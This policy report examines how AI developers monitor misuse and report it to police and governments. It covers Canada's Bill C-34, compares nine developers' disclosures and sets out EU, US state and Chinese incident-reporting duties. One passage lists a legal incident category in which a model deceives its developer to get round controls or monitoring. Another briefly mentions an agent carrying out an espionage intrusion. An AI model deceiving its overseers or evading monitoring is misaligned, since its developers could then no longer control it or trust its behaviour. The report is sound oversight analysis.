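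Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a Charter Statement tabled on 19 October, lists the constitutional rights that the bill affects, including freedom of expression, liberty, equality and protection against unreasonable search. Such a statement informs Parliament and is not a legal opinion on whether the bill is valid. If Parliament amended the bill to compel reports, the protection against unreasonable search would probably matter more, because companies would have to pass private conversations to the state. A later section discusses constitutional limits on compelled searches.

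The bill is now before the House of Commons heritage committee. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that the committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. By 5 December only one day of testimony remained, and the committee was due to turn to amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026). The main disputes there are over a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech, so police referrals may get little attention. Officials told reporters in June that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. On that timetable, the Commission would start work around the end of 2028.

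### Whether the law should compel reports

David Eby, British Columbia's premier at the time of the shooting, called for a national minimum threshold for reporting. He argued that companies cannot be trusted to set their own thresholds when they face no apparent consequences for missing them. A common threshold would also lead companies to treat users more equally. At present, one company might report a conversation to the police while another only closes the account, and the user cannot know which to expect.

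A law could also protect companies that report. Companies may face lawsuits or public anger for naming an innocent user, but also for staying silent. The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police* covers a lawsuit by the province and a local school district that no court has yet decided. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reported that in November the departing attorney general asked the incoming government to continue the lawsuit. If such claims succeed and no statute defines the threshold for reporting, companies may start to report almost anything. With a clear duty to report, and protection for reports made in good faith, they would at least know when they may stay silent.

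Van Dort wants lawmakers to create a duty to report violent threats, modeled on the US duty to report child sexual abuse material. Providers already have to report any such material they learn of to a national tipline, and the largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 if they don't. For violent threats, a provider would send flagged content to a tipline, and independent experts would decide whether to involve the police.

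Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions. Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, thinks that the comparison with reporting violent threats fails, because to report a threat a company must interpret language and predict what someone will do. Health professionals find this difficult even when they know a patient's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, and a chatbot company usually has only the chat.

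Diab's account of the case can also support the opposite conclusion. The police knew about the hospital stays and the guns, and OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios. Other companies' services held more information. Castanet mentions a simulated mall shooting built on Roblox, a gaming platform. According to a US criminal complaint that Mother Jones describes, in her last six months the shooter also talked daily on Discord, a messaging platform, with an alleged co-conspirator, who has pleaded not guilty. A company that lacks context is poorly placed to judge whether a user is dangerous or harmless. Missing context is therefore a better reason to let someone else make the final judgment than to tell nobody.

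Diab replies that the police, already strained by cybercrime and digital evidence, would then have to gather the missing context for every referral. A legal duty would make this worse if it punished companies for failing to report but not for mistaken reports, because they would report doubtful cases to be safe. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown recalls that automatic reporting of child abuse images caught parents who had photographed their children in the bath. Serious threats are so rare among violent messages that even an accurate system would mostly flag harmless people, as the earlier arithmetic on false alarms suggests. Some of them could be harmed if a police visit frightened them and escalated, a risk Van Dort acknowledges.

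A body of trained assessors between the companies and the police could filter out many of these reports. Diab accepts that it might reduce over-reporting and make decisions more accountable, but he objects that it would receive the same fragments of conversation as the companies. Assessors could do better if they could also consult police and health records, but a public body would be compiling files on people, most of whom had done nothing wrong, because of what they had typed to a chatbot. Lawmakers could also reduce over-reporting by penalising a company for having no proper review process, or for overruling its own reviewers without giving reasons, rather than for each threat it misses.

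Diab also fears that people will stop confiding in chatbots if anything they say could lead to a police report. He offers no measurement of this effect, which would be hard to measure, but the people who stop may include those who most need to talk. Supporters of a duty to report can answer that OpenAI already scans conversations and refers some users to police, so a duty that begins only when a company knows of a threat would require no new scanning. Published thresholds, as Bill C-34 proposes, would reassure people who only want to describe a dark mood, though they would also show someone planning an attack what to leave out. Diab argues that any reporting system relies on companies continuously interpreting private speech. He has a point, because companies could avoid such a duty by not scanning, and lawmakers might then require them to scan.

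Diab would prefer the government to negotiate voluntary standards with each large provider, with help from the police and mental health experts in writing them. OpenAI has already agreed to set up a direct line of contact with the RCMP and to review past cases again. Such agreements can take effect years before the new regulator starts work, but a company can abandon them, and they do not bind providers that never sign.

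The reporting threshold may matter more than whether reporting is compulsory. A law that required reports only of credible and imminent danger would probably have changed nothing in June 2025, and Van Dort concedes that a mandatory law may not resolve cases like this one. A lower threshold would probably have covered this case but also led to more mistaken reports, and nobody outside the companies knows how many more. OpenAI's review of its past year of flagged messages could provide an estimate if the company published how many users it newly referred and the police disclosed how many of them turned out to be dangerous. Lawmakers should ask for both figures before they choose a threshold.

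## Comparing what the developers do

Regulators, journalists and customers who want to compare how developers monitor misuse usually have only the developers' public documents to work from. Some developers publish detailed reports and others publish almost nothing, so it helps to ask the same questions about each.

### A checklist for outsiders

An outsider can look for answers to these six questions in public documents. It helps to copy the sentence that answers each question and note its date, because companies revise their policies and don't always explain the change.

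1. Does the company describe how it monitors the use of its models? A good description covers which products it monitors, whether people as well as software read conversations, and what leads to a review.
2. Does it state the exceptions? The usual ones are customers with zero data retention, models that a cloud company resells, and models whose weights anyone can download.
3. Does it publish reports on misuse, with totals? Case studies show what the company can catch. Totals for accounts flagged, reviewed and banned, and for successful appeals, would show how often it acts and how often it is wrong.
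4. Does it publish the conditions under which it refers a user to the police?
5. Does it promise to tell a government about serious misuse? The details to look for are the triggering event, the recipient, the deadline, and whether the company "will" share information or only "may".
6. Does anyone outside the company check the monitoring? Many outside tests measure whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but they don't show whether anyone reviewed the account that made it.

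### Nine developers compared

Two studies have already gathered much of the evidence. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers every developer in the table below except Microsoft, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's home page listed no newer edition in early December. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the documents in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks.

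Table entries dated June 2026 come from the index, and those dated December 2025 come from Stelling and colleagues. The others come from documents and press reports described in earlier sections, except for OpenAI's count of networks, which the company gave in October 2025. "No information" means that the institute's researchers looked and found none.

| Developer | Monitoring and its exceptions | Misuse reports and totals | Promise to tell governments | Outside checks |
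|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Describes logs, classifiers and human review; approved customers can get exemptions (2026) | Regular reports since February 2024, including one in July 2026; over 40 networks by October 2025 | None in writing (June 2026) | May have outsiders test safeguards (December 2025) |
| Anthropic | Describes classifiers, retention and human review; exemptions vary by model (November 2026) | Regular reports, including one in September 2026; some enforcement totals (June 2026) | Will report serious incidents by legal deadlines (June 2026) | Outside reviews of procedure and of risk reports (June 2026) |
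| Google | Describes logging for its API and cloud; business administrators set some retention periods (2025 and 2026) | One report, from January 2025 (June 2026) | Aims to share information if a model poses a material, unmitigated risk (June 2026) | Optional outside advice (December 2025) |
| Meta | Lists output monitoring, but not the level of capability that requires it (December 2025) | No misuse reports listed; will update a model's safety report after a major incident (June 2026) | Summaries of risk from internal use, "as appropriate" (June 2026) | May consult outsiders; no audit promised (December 2025) |
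| xAI | Lists output monitoring, with the same gap as Meta (December 2025); moderation varies by account type (November 2026) | No information (June 2026) | No information (June 2026) | May consult outsiders; no audit promised (December 2025) |
| Microsoft | Describes automated and human review on Azure; approved customers can get exemptions (2025) | Not covered by the index | Not covered by the index | Promises internal audit; no firm promise of an outside one (December 2025) |
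| Mistral | No safety framework (June 2026) | No information (June 2026) | No information (June 2026) | No safety framework (June 2026) |
| DeepSeek | No safety framework (June 2026) | Index gives legal duties only (June 2026) | Index gives legal duties only (June 2026) | No safety framework (June 2026) |
| Alibaba | No safety framework; a model team and a security team share safety work (June 2026) | Index gives legal duties only (June 2026) | Index gives legal duties only (June 2026) | No safety framework (June 2026) |

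A company without a safety framework may still describe its monitoring elsewhere, such as in its terms of service. The table also has no column for police referrals, because none of the index's indicators covers them. OpenAI outlined its criteria for referrals in O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government, but the index offers no way to compare them with other companies'.

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing enforcement totals. According to the Future of Life Institute, an Anthropic web page gives the number of accounts the company has banned, appeals it has processed, reports it has made of child sexual abuse material, and requests it has received from law enforcement. These figures don't measure how much misuse escapes enforcement.

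The promises to governments cover different events. Anthropic's compliance framework explains how staff identify an incident, notify an "AI Incident Commander", assemble experts and report to the authorities. Google and Meta make promises about the model rather than its users. Google aims to share information when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and the risk has not been mitigated, while Meta offers summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Neither promise would lead the company to report the fraud ring.

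OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any external body, but it did share information with authorities about the Cambodian scam network it exposed in July. A written promise would still be useful, because outsiders could object if the company broke it.

Companies also share information with each other, but outsiders learn little about it. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had exchanged the kinds of information their agreement covers. It did not disclose which firms had taken part or what they had shared. The institute found no information about such sharing by xAI or Mistral.

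Outside checks are the weakest part of the comparison. Stelling and colleagues found that only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described any process for outsiders to verify safeguards against misuse, and both kept it discretionary. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. GAO's covert tests did provide an outside check on four chatbots, but the agency did not say which platform produced each result. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, mentions OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators" but does not say whether they examine misuse monitoring.

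### What the independent ratings measure

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency. The median overall score was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

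Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored 40% for their safeguards against misuse, and the other companies scored between 10% and 30%. OpenAI scored highest, with 75%, for explaining what its safeguards should achieve, because its stated aims include monitoring usage as well as resisting jailbreaks and restricting access to vetted users. But no company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 43% for checking whether safeguards of all kinds remain effective, while half of the companies scored 10% or less.

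For the AI Safety Index, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades. It also surveyed the nine companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

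The table below gives the results. "Risk treatment" is the part of the framework study that covers safeguards, monitoring, security against model theft, and protection against loss of control.

| Developer | Framework score, overall | Framework score, risk treatment | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | C | B- |
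| Google | 20% | 27% | C | B- |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | Not covered | Not covered |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | F | D |
| Alibaba | No framework | No framework | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | No framework | No framework | F | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | No framework | F | D- |

The index gives OpenAI an overall grade of C in its tables but C+ in its text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 fits the C, because C+ starts at 2.3.

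Anthropic's B+ for information sharing is weak evidence that it catches more misuse than OpenAI or Google. The grade combines ten indicators, and only one concerns incident reports and notices to governments. Others cover whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and whether it endorsed a statement against building superintelligence. A separate indicator on "internal monitoring" concerns models that misbehave while the company's own staff use them, not customers who misuse them.

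Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, these include post-deployment monitoring. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though the researchers had made several indicators harder to meet. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. The paper behind the index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), identifies the use and impact of released models as one of the subjects on which companies disclose least.

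All these ratings are based more on documents than on conduct. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they may underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that breaks its promises.

Published frameworks seem to understate what some developers do and overstate what others do. Google scored slightly below Meta in the framework study, partly because Meta makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release, while Google uses phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Yet Google has deployed probes to detect misuse of Gemini, and the study doesn't count work that appears only in research papers. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers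 usually publish them. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's is for a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Why practice is uneven

Part of the difference comes from who the customers are. A developer with a popular consumer app has direct records of millions of people, while many business customers negotiate for the developer to keep as little data as possible. Stanford CRFM nevertheless found that the four companies focused on business customers were considerably more transparent than the rest, probably because corporate buyers ask for documents before they sign a contract. The gap was especially wide on how companies build their models, where the business-focused firms earned about five times as many points, so the finding doesn't show that they monitor misuse more closely.

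Monitoring also requires people to review flagged conversations and investigate networks of accounts. A company with few reviewers may rely on automatic refusals instead, leaving it with fewer cases to describe. The safety index contains only indirect evidence on staffing. Its experts raised Alibaba's framework grade slightly for having a dedicated safety team, and the institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

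Publishing takes staff time too. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored much higher if they prepared their own transparency reports and worked with the researchers to improve their disclosures. Only 30% of the companies they contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. A low score may therefore reflect a company's unwillingness to spend time on reporting as well as what it does about misuse.

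When a cloud company resells a model and does the monitoring itself, as Amazon does on Bedrock and Microsoft does for OpenAI's models, the developer may have little to report. A comparison of developers can therefore miss misuse that a cloud company detected. The cloud company may also see little benefit in publicising crimes that involved another firm's product.

Developers that release weights can't see what people do with the downloaded copies, which may explain some of the silence from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. But these companies also run models on their own servers, and they could describe how they monitor those. DeepSeek had records of its users' chats, which Wiz's researchers found in an exposed database. Releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness in other respects. In the transparency index, the open-weight developers IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta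 and Alibaba averaged 30.

Legal exposure can discourage developers from making detailed promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may create liability. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer "may" to "will" even when the company intends to act. In China, by contrast, providers must report users' misuse to the authorities, so a company can comply without publishing anything. The Future of Life Institute suggests that such legal differences may partly explain why Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments.

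Companies also worry about their reputations. A developer that publishes a case admits that criminals found its product useful, while a rival that publishes nothing may look safer. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the transparency index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to earn very high ones. Concern for reputation may also help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI publish accounts of operations they stopped, which reflect well on their investigators, but don't publish estimates of how many they missed. A high estimate would mainly help competitors and critics.

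### What missing reports and long case lists can show

A company that publishes no misuse reports may still monitor for misuse. Anthropic was already using Clio to find and ban abusive accounts in 2024, but its earliest misuse report on the institute's list dates from March 2025. The institute found no misuse reports from xAI, yet the company currently moderates accounts and varies how strictly it does so.

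The report may also exist but be missing from the institute's list. The list gives the same title for OpenAI's May and August 2024 reports, which suggests an error, and it includes nothing from Google after January 2025. An outsider should check the company's own site before concluding that it has published nothing.

If a developer publishes no reports on misuse, that is still some evidence that it doesn't monitor for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of 100 developers monitor misuse and half of those publish reports, while the other 20 have nothing to publish. Sixty developers would then publish nothing, and 20 of those would do no monitoring. Learning that a developer publishes nothing would raise the chance that it does no monitoring from 20% to 33%. That is a good reason to ask the company for an explanation, though it is still twice as likely to be monitoring as not.

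A company can report more cases of misuse than another even if its model is misused less, because the number of published cases depends on how many offenders use the model, what share of them the company detects, and what share of those it chooses to describe. Suppose company A has 1,000 offenders, detects half of them and publishes 4% of the cases it detects. It reports 20 cases. Company B has five times as many offenders, but it detects only 5% of them and publishes 2% of those cases, so it reports only five.

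Companies also count different things. OpenAI's total of more than 40 refers to networks, each of which may include many accounts, while Anthropic's study of cyber misuse counted individual accounts. OpenAI observed in February 2026 that offenders may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. If two companies report the same operation, adding their totals counts it twice, and if only one reports it, the other's model wrongly appears not to have been used.

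If each company published how many accounts it has, has investigated and has banned, outsiders could compare enforcement rates, but they still could not tell a company with little misuse from one that misses most of it. An independent tester could estimate the share of misuse each company detects by opening similar test accounts with all of them, making the same suspicious requests, and recording which accounts were reviewed and how quickly. The companies would have to agree to share their review records afterwards, because the tester could not tell from the chat window alone whether anyone had reviewed an account.

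## Meeting the duties that law now imposes

Much of the monitoring described so far is voluntary, but the EU, China and three US states now have laws that require some developers to do part of it. (Canada's Bill C-34 is still before Parliament.) The laws differ most in which events a developer must report. In the EU, a single death can be enough to require a report. The US states generally require a report of misuse only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. China requires developers to report any illegal activity by a user.

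### Whom the EU's AI Act covers

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models on the EU market. According to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the current threshold is more than 10^25 arithmetic operations used in training. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on Article 55 assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they place such a model on the EU market.

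These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET explains that regulators will assume a company complies with the Act if it follows the Code. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support for the Code, while Meta announced it would not sign. Meta must still meet its duties under Article 55 and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

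Articles 72 and 73 of the Act also deal with monitoring and incidents, but they apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A general-purpose model does not fall under them merely because it is powerful.

### What a signatory has to look for and record

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to carry out "appropriate" post-market monitoring. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists 11 example methods. Two bear directly on misuse: logging and analysing a model's inputs and outputs in ways that preserve privacy, and collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and any incidents that follow. The others include user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model.

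Signatories must take these examples into account but need not adopt any particular one. A developer could therefore argue that it complies without logging conversations, for example by relying on users' reports and outside research. That argument is weaker for the developer's own app, because a signatory that builds its model into a product must also monitor the model there.

The monitoring is also meant only to find out whether systemic risks are still acceptable. Every signatory must assess four of these risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also consider other large risks to public safety and fundamental rights. A five-person investment scam probably falls outside all of these, so a signatory could follow the Code without looking for one.

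The Code sets no general retention period for conversations, but it requires signatories to document serious incidents and keep that documentation for at least five years. A full incident report includes the inputs that led the model to produce the harmful output, and the Code's recitals acknowledge that such information may disappear before the company learns of the incident. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days, or that never stores them because of a zero-retention contract, may be unable to supply those inputs. It has to report only what it knows and note what is missing, so not having the prompts does not in itself breach the reporting duty. But the Commission could reasonably ask whether a company that kept no such records had suitable processes for tracking incidents.

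### EU deadlines and penalties

Commitment 9 of the Code sets the time for a first report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, and to national authorities where applicable. The limit depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
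- ten days for a person's death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company need only suspect that the model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm, directly or indirectly. After the first report, it must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

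The Commission has issued a template for these reports, which the law firm act legal describes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal thinks it remains to be seen whether that will hold in practice. The deadlines are also part of the voluntary Code. Article 55 itself requires reports "without undue delay", so a company that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline.

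Developers may have to report ordinary misuse under these rules. The espionage operation GTG-1002, in which an agent broke into government and infrastructure targets, would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach if it affected the EU today. The fraud ring is harder to classify. A victim's lost savings might be "serious harm to property", for which the Code sets no minimum sum, but the developer could argue that its model, which polished letters, did not cause the loss. If a developer blocks an attacker before he harms anyone, that is a "near miss", which the developer does not have to report separately. This spares the AI Office thousands of reports about failed attempts, but the office will learn about only a small part of what companies' investigators find.

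Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

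The Commission can also demand any further information it needs to check compliance. This power comes closest to a right of access to usage data. It might justify a request for statistics on flagged accounts or for evidence that a monitoring system works, but it would not let the Commission collect conversations simply to study how people misuse AI. Under Measure 3.5, independent evaluators must also get free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, but only to test it, not to see what its users do.

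### How far the EU's open-source exemption goes

The AI Act exempts some open-source developers from duties to document their models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company that publishes the weights of such a model has the same Article 55 duties as the developer of a closed one.

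The Code's one allowance for open weights is that signatories no longer have to protect weights from theft once they have published them. They must still monitor and report incidents. Developers have no logs from downloaded copies, but they can still search malware and public forums. The Code also requires them to check sources such as police and media reports for serious incidents.

It is less clear when these duties end. Under the Code, post-market monitoring lasts until the model is retired from being made available on the market. A developer might remove its download page and claim that monitoring can stop, even though other websites still offer copies. The Commission could reply that a model anyone can still download has not left the market. The Commission's power to recall a model is similarly limited because a company can stop distributing weights but can't retrieve them from people's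 computers.

### Three state laws with nearly the same rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's version, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois' SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

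All three state laws apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be subject to Article 55 in Europe but to none of the state laws. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state and exempts academic institutions. SB 53 has neither limit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of models above the threshold will operate in all three states.

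None of the laws directly requires a company to look for misuse. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company that commits in its framework to running classifiers over customers' traffic breaks the law if it doesn't run them, but vague commitments leave little to enforce. Illinois will not require a framework until January 2028.

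The laws also do not require developers to keep prompts or answers. A company that redacts a document before publishing it must keep the full version for five years, but that rule covers the company's own documents, not its users' activity.

Governments get limited access too. Large developers must send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Illinois also requires an independent audit each year from 2028. The auditor can see all the material reasonably needed to check compliance, including unredacted documents, and the company must publish the report with sensitive parts removed. An auditor could therefore check whether a company runs the monitoring it committed to in its framework. This is a useful advance on voluntary outside checks, though the auditor judges compliance and does not measure how much misuse the company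 misses. The next section covers pending US bills that would give public bodies more access.

### Whether ordinary misuse is reportable in the three states

Developers of any size that meet the computing threshold must report a "critical safety incident". California requires a report to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. New York requires a report to an office in its Department of Financial Services within 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours. According to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, reports there go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

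Each law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident (for Illinois, in the version its Senate passed):

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

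Misuse by a customer will normally have to fit the second category, which is narrowly defined. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

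The fraud ring falls far short of this definition. Theft by false pretences is on the list of crimes, but five people supervise the model, and their takings would have to exceed $1 billion. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified regardless of the death toll, because conversations about guns and mass shootings are not among the three kinds of conduct it covers. GTG-1002 comes closer, since the agent did much of the work itself, but Anthropic's published accounts describe no deaths and no damage on that scale.

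A cautious lawyer could read the second category more broadly, because it covers harm "resulting from" a catastrophic risk without stating that the harm itself must reach the threshold. Suppose an unsupervised agent attacks a power grid and could have killed hundreds, but engineers stop it after two people are hurt. The developer might have to report those two injuries as harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, and doing so would be prudent. But even this broader reading requires a catastrophic risk, so it would not cover ordinary fraud, stalking or most hacking.

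All three laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so a developer that reads a customer's credible plan to kill one person has no duty under these laws to report it.

A developer must report a single death caused by its losing control of an agent, but need not report that criminals deliberately used its model to kill 40 people. Legislators had reasons to set a high threshold for reporting misuse, because a lower one would send state agencies large numbers of reports about private individuals, and the police already handle ordinary crime. But as a result, California's annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, may contain very little about misuse. New York's office could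 fill part of this gap, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, though it is unclear whether that power covers misuse below the catastrophic threshold.

SB 53 gives little protection to employees who think their company is ignoring misuse. It protects staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents when they disclose a danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. An investigator who thought her employer should have reported a fraud ring would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

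### Penalties and open weights in the United States

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation also applies when a large developer fails to report an incident. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists the same amounts for Illinois. In California and New York, these fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but does not face a fine for failing to. New York can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for not filing a required statement about its owners and contacts.

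These fines are small compared with the EU's. A company with annual turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for breaching Article 55. A $1 million fine would probably deter a company of that size less than the publicity of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would.

The three laws have no exemption for open weights. They define deploying a model as making it available to others for purposes such as use, modification or copying, so publishing its weights counts as deployment. The developer must publish a transparency report on release and report any critical safety incident it discovers later. But only a company that did the large-scale training counts as a frontier developer, so these laws impose no duties on someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards, or on a hosting provider that rents the model out.

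The first category of incident, which concerns weights, may apply to open models even though nobody needs to steal published weights. A licence may forbid users to remove the safeguards. If someone removes them anyway and a person dies as a result, the developer might have to report an "unauthorized modification". The laws would then cover one kind of ordinary misuse, but only if the developer found out about it.

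All three states let a developer meet some of its duties by following equivalent federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the federal rules must match Illinois's own on incident reports, risk reduction and independent audits.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It therefore adds no legal duty to look for misuse, keep records, report to the government or give the government access to data.

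The accord could still lead outsiders to examine the companies' controls before Illinois requires audits in 2028, if the companies appoint auditors soon. How much this would help misuse monitoring depends on what the auditors agree to check. A company could also write its promises under the accord into the framework it publishes in California. SB 53 would then require it to keep the promises that concern catastrophic risk.

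### China's interim measures

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers that a user is using the service for illegal activities, it must take measures such as warning the user or restricting or suspending the service, keep the relevant records, and report to the authorities.

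The second part is the broadest reporting duty of any law discussed here. It sets no minimum level of harm, so a provider in China that discovered the fraud ring would have to report it even if no victim had yet paid. Article 14 sets no deadline for reporting and no period for keeping the records. It also does not expressly require providers to search for illegal activity, but the measures make them responsible for the content they produce, which gives them a strong reason to look. Article 11 forbids providers to unlawfully store prompts and usage records that identify users.

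The measures also require providers to assist official inspections and supply the necessary data. They leave most penalties to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

A democratic government should be wary of copying Article 14. Chinese law treats some political speech as illegal, so a duty to report all illegal activity can expose dissidents as well as fraudsters. Limiting the duty to a list of serious crimes would avoid much of that danger and reduce the number of trivial cases sent to the authorities.

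Article 14 does not appear to apply to weights released abroad. Article 2 limits the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, and excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. If a Chinese company publishes weights and a gang in another country runs them, the company is not providing the gang with a service in China. If another firm builds a public chatbot in China on the same weights, that firm becomes the provider and has to report the misuse it discovers. DeepSeek and Alibaba can therefore have a broad duty to report misuse of their Chinese apps, but no duty under Article 14 to report misuse of copies of their models overseas.

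### A ransomware attack on a hospital

Suppose a gang uses a closed model to write ransomware and plan an attack on a hospital in Lyon. The malware locks the hospital's records, ambulances have to go elsewhere, and one patient dies during the delay. Repairs cost €30 million. The developer is a large American company that has signed the EU's Code and trained the model with more than 10^26 operations. On 1 March 2027, it connects the attack to three accounts and bans them.

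Under the Code, the developer must send the AI Office a first report on the cyberattack by 6 March. If it already suspects that the attack caused the death, it has until 11 March to report that, but it would be simpler to cover both in the first report. The developer should also ask at once whether the disruption is irreversible, because a two-day deadline makes the report due by 3 March if the records are permanently lost and the hospital counts as critical infrastructure. That deadline probably does not apply if the hospital can restore its records from backups. Where applicable, the developer must also send the report to national authorities.

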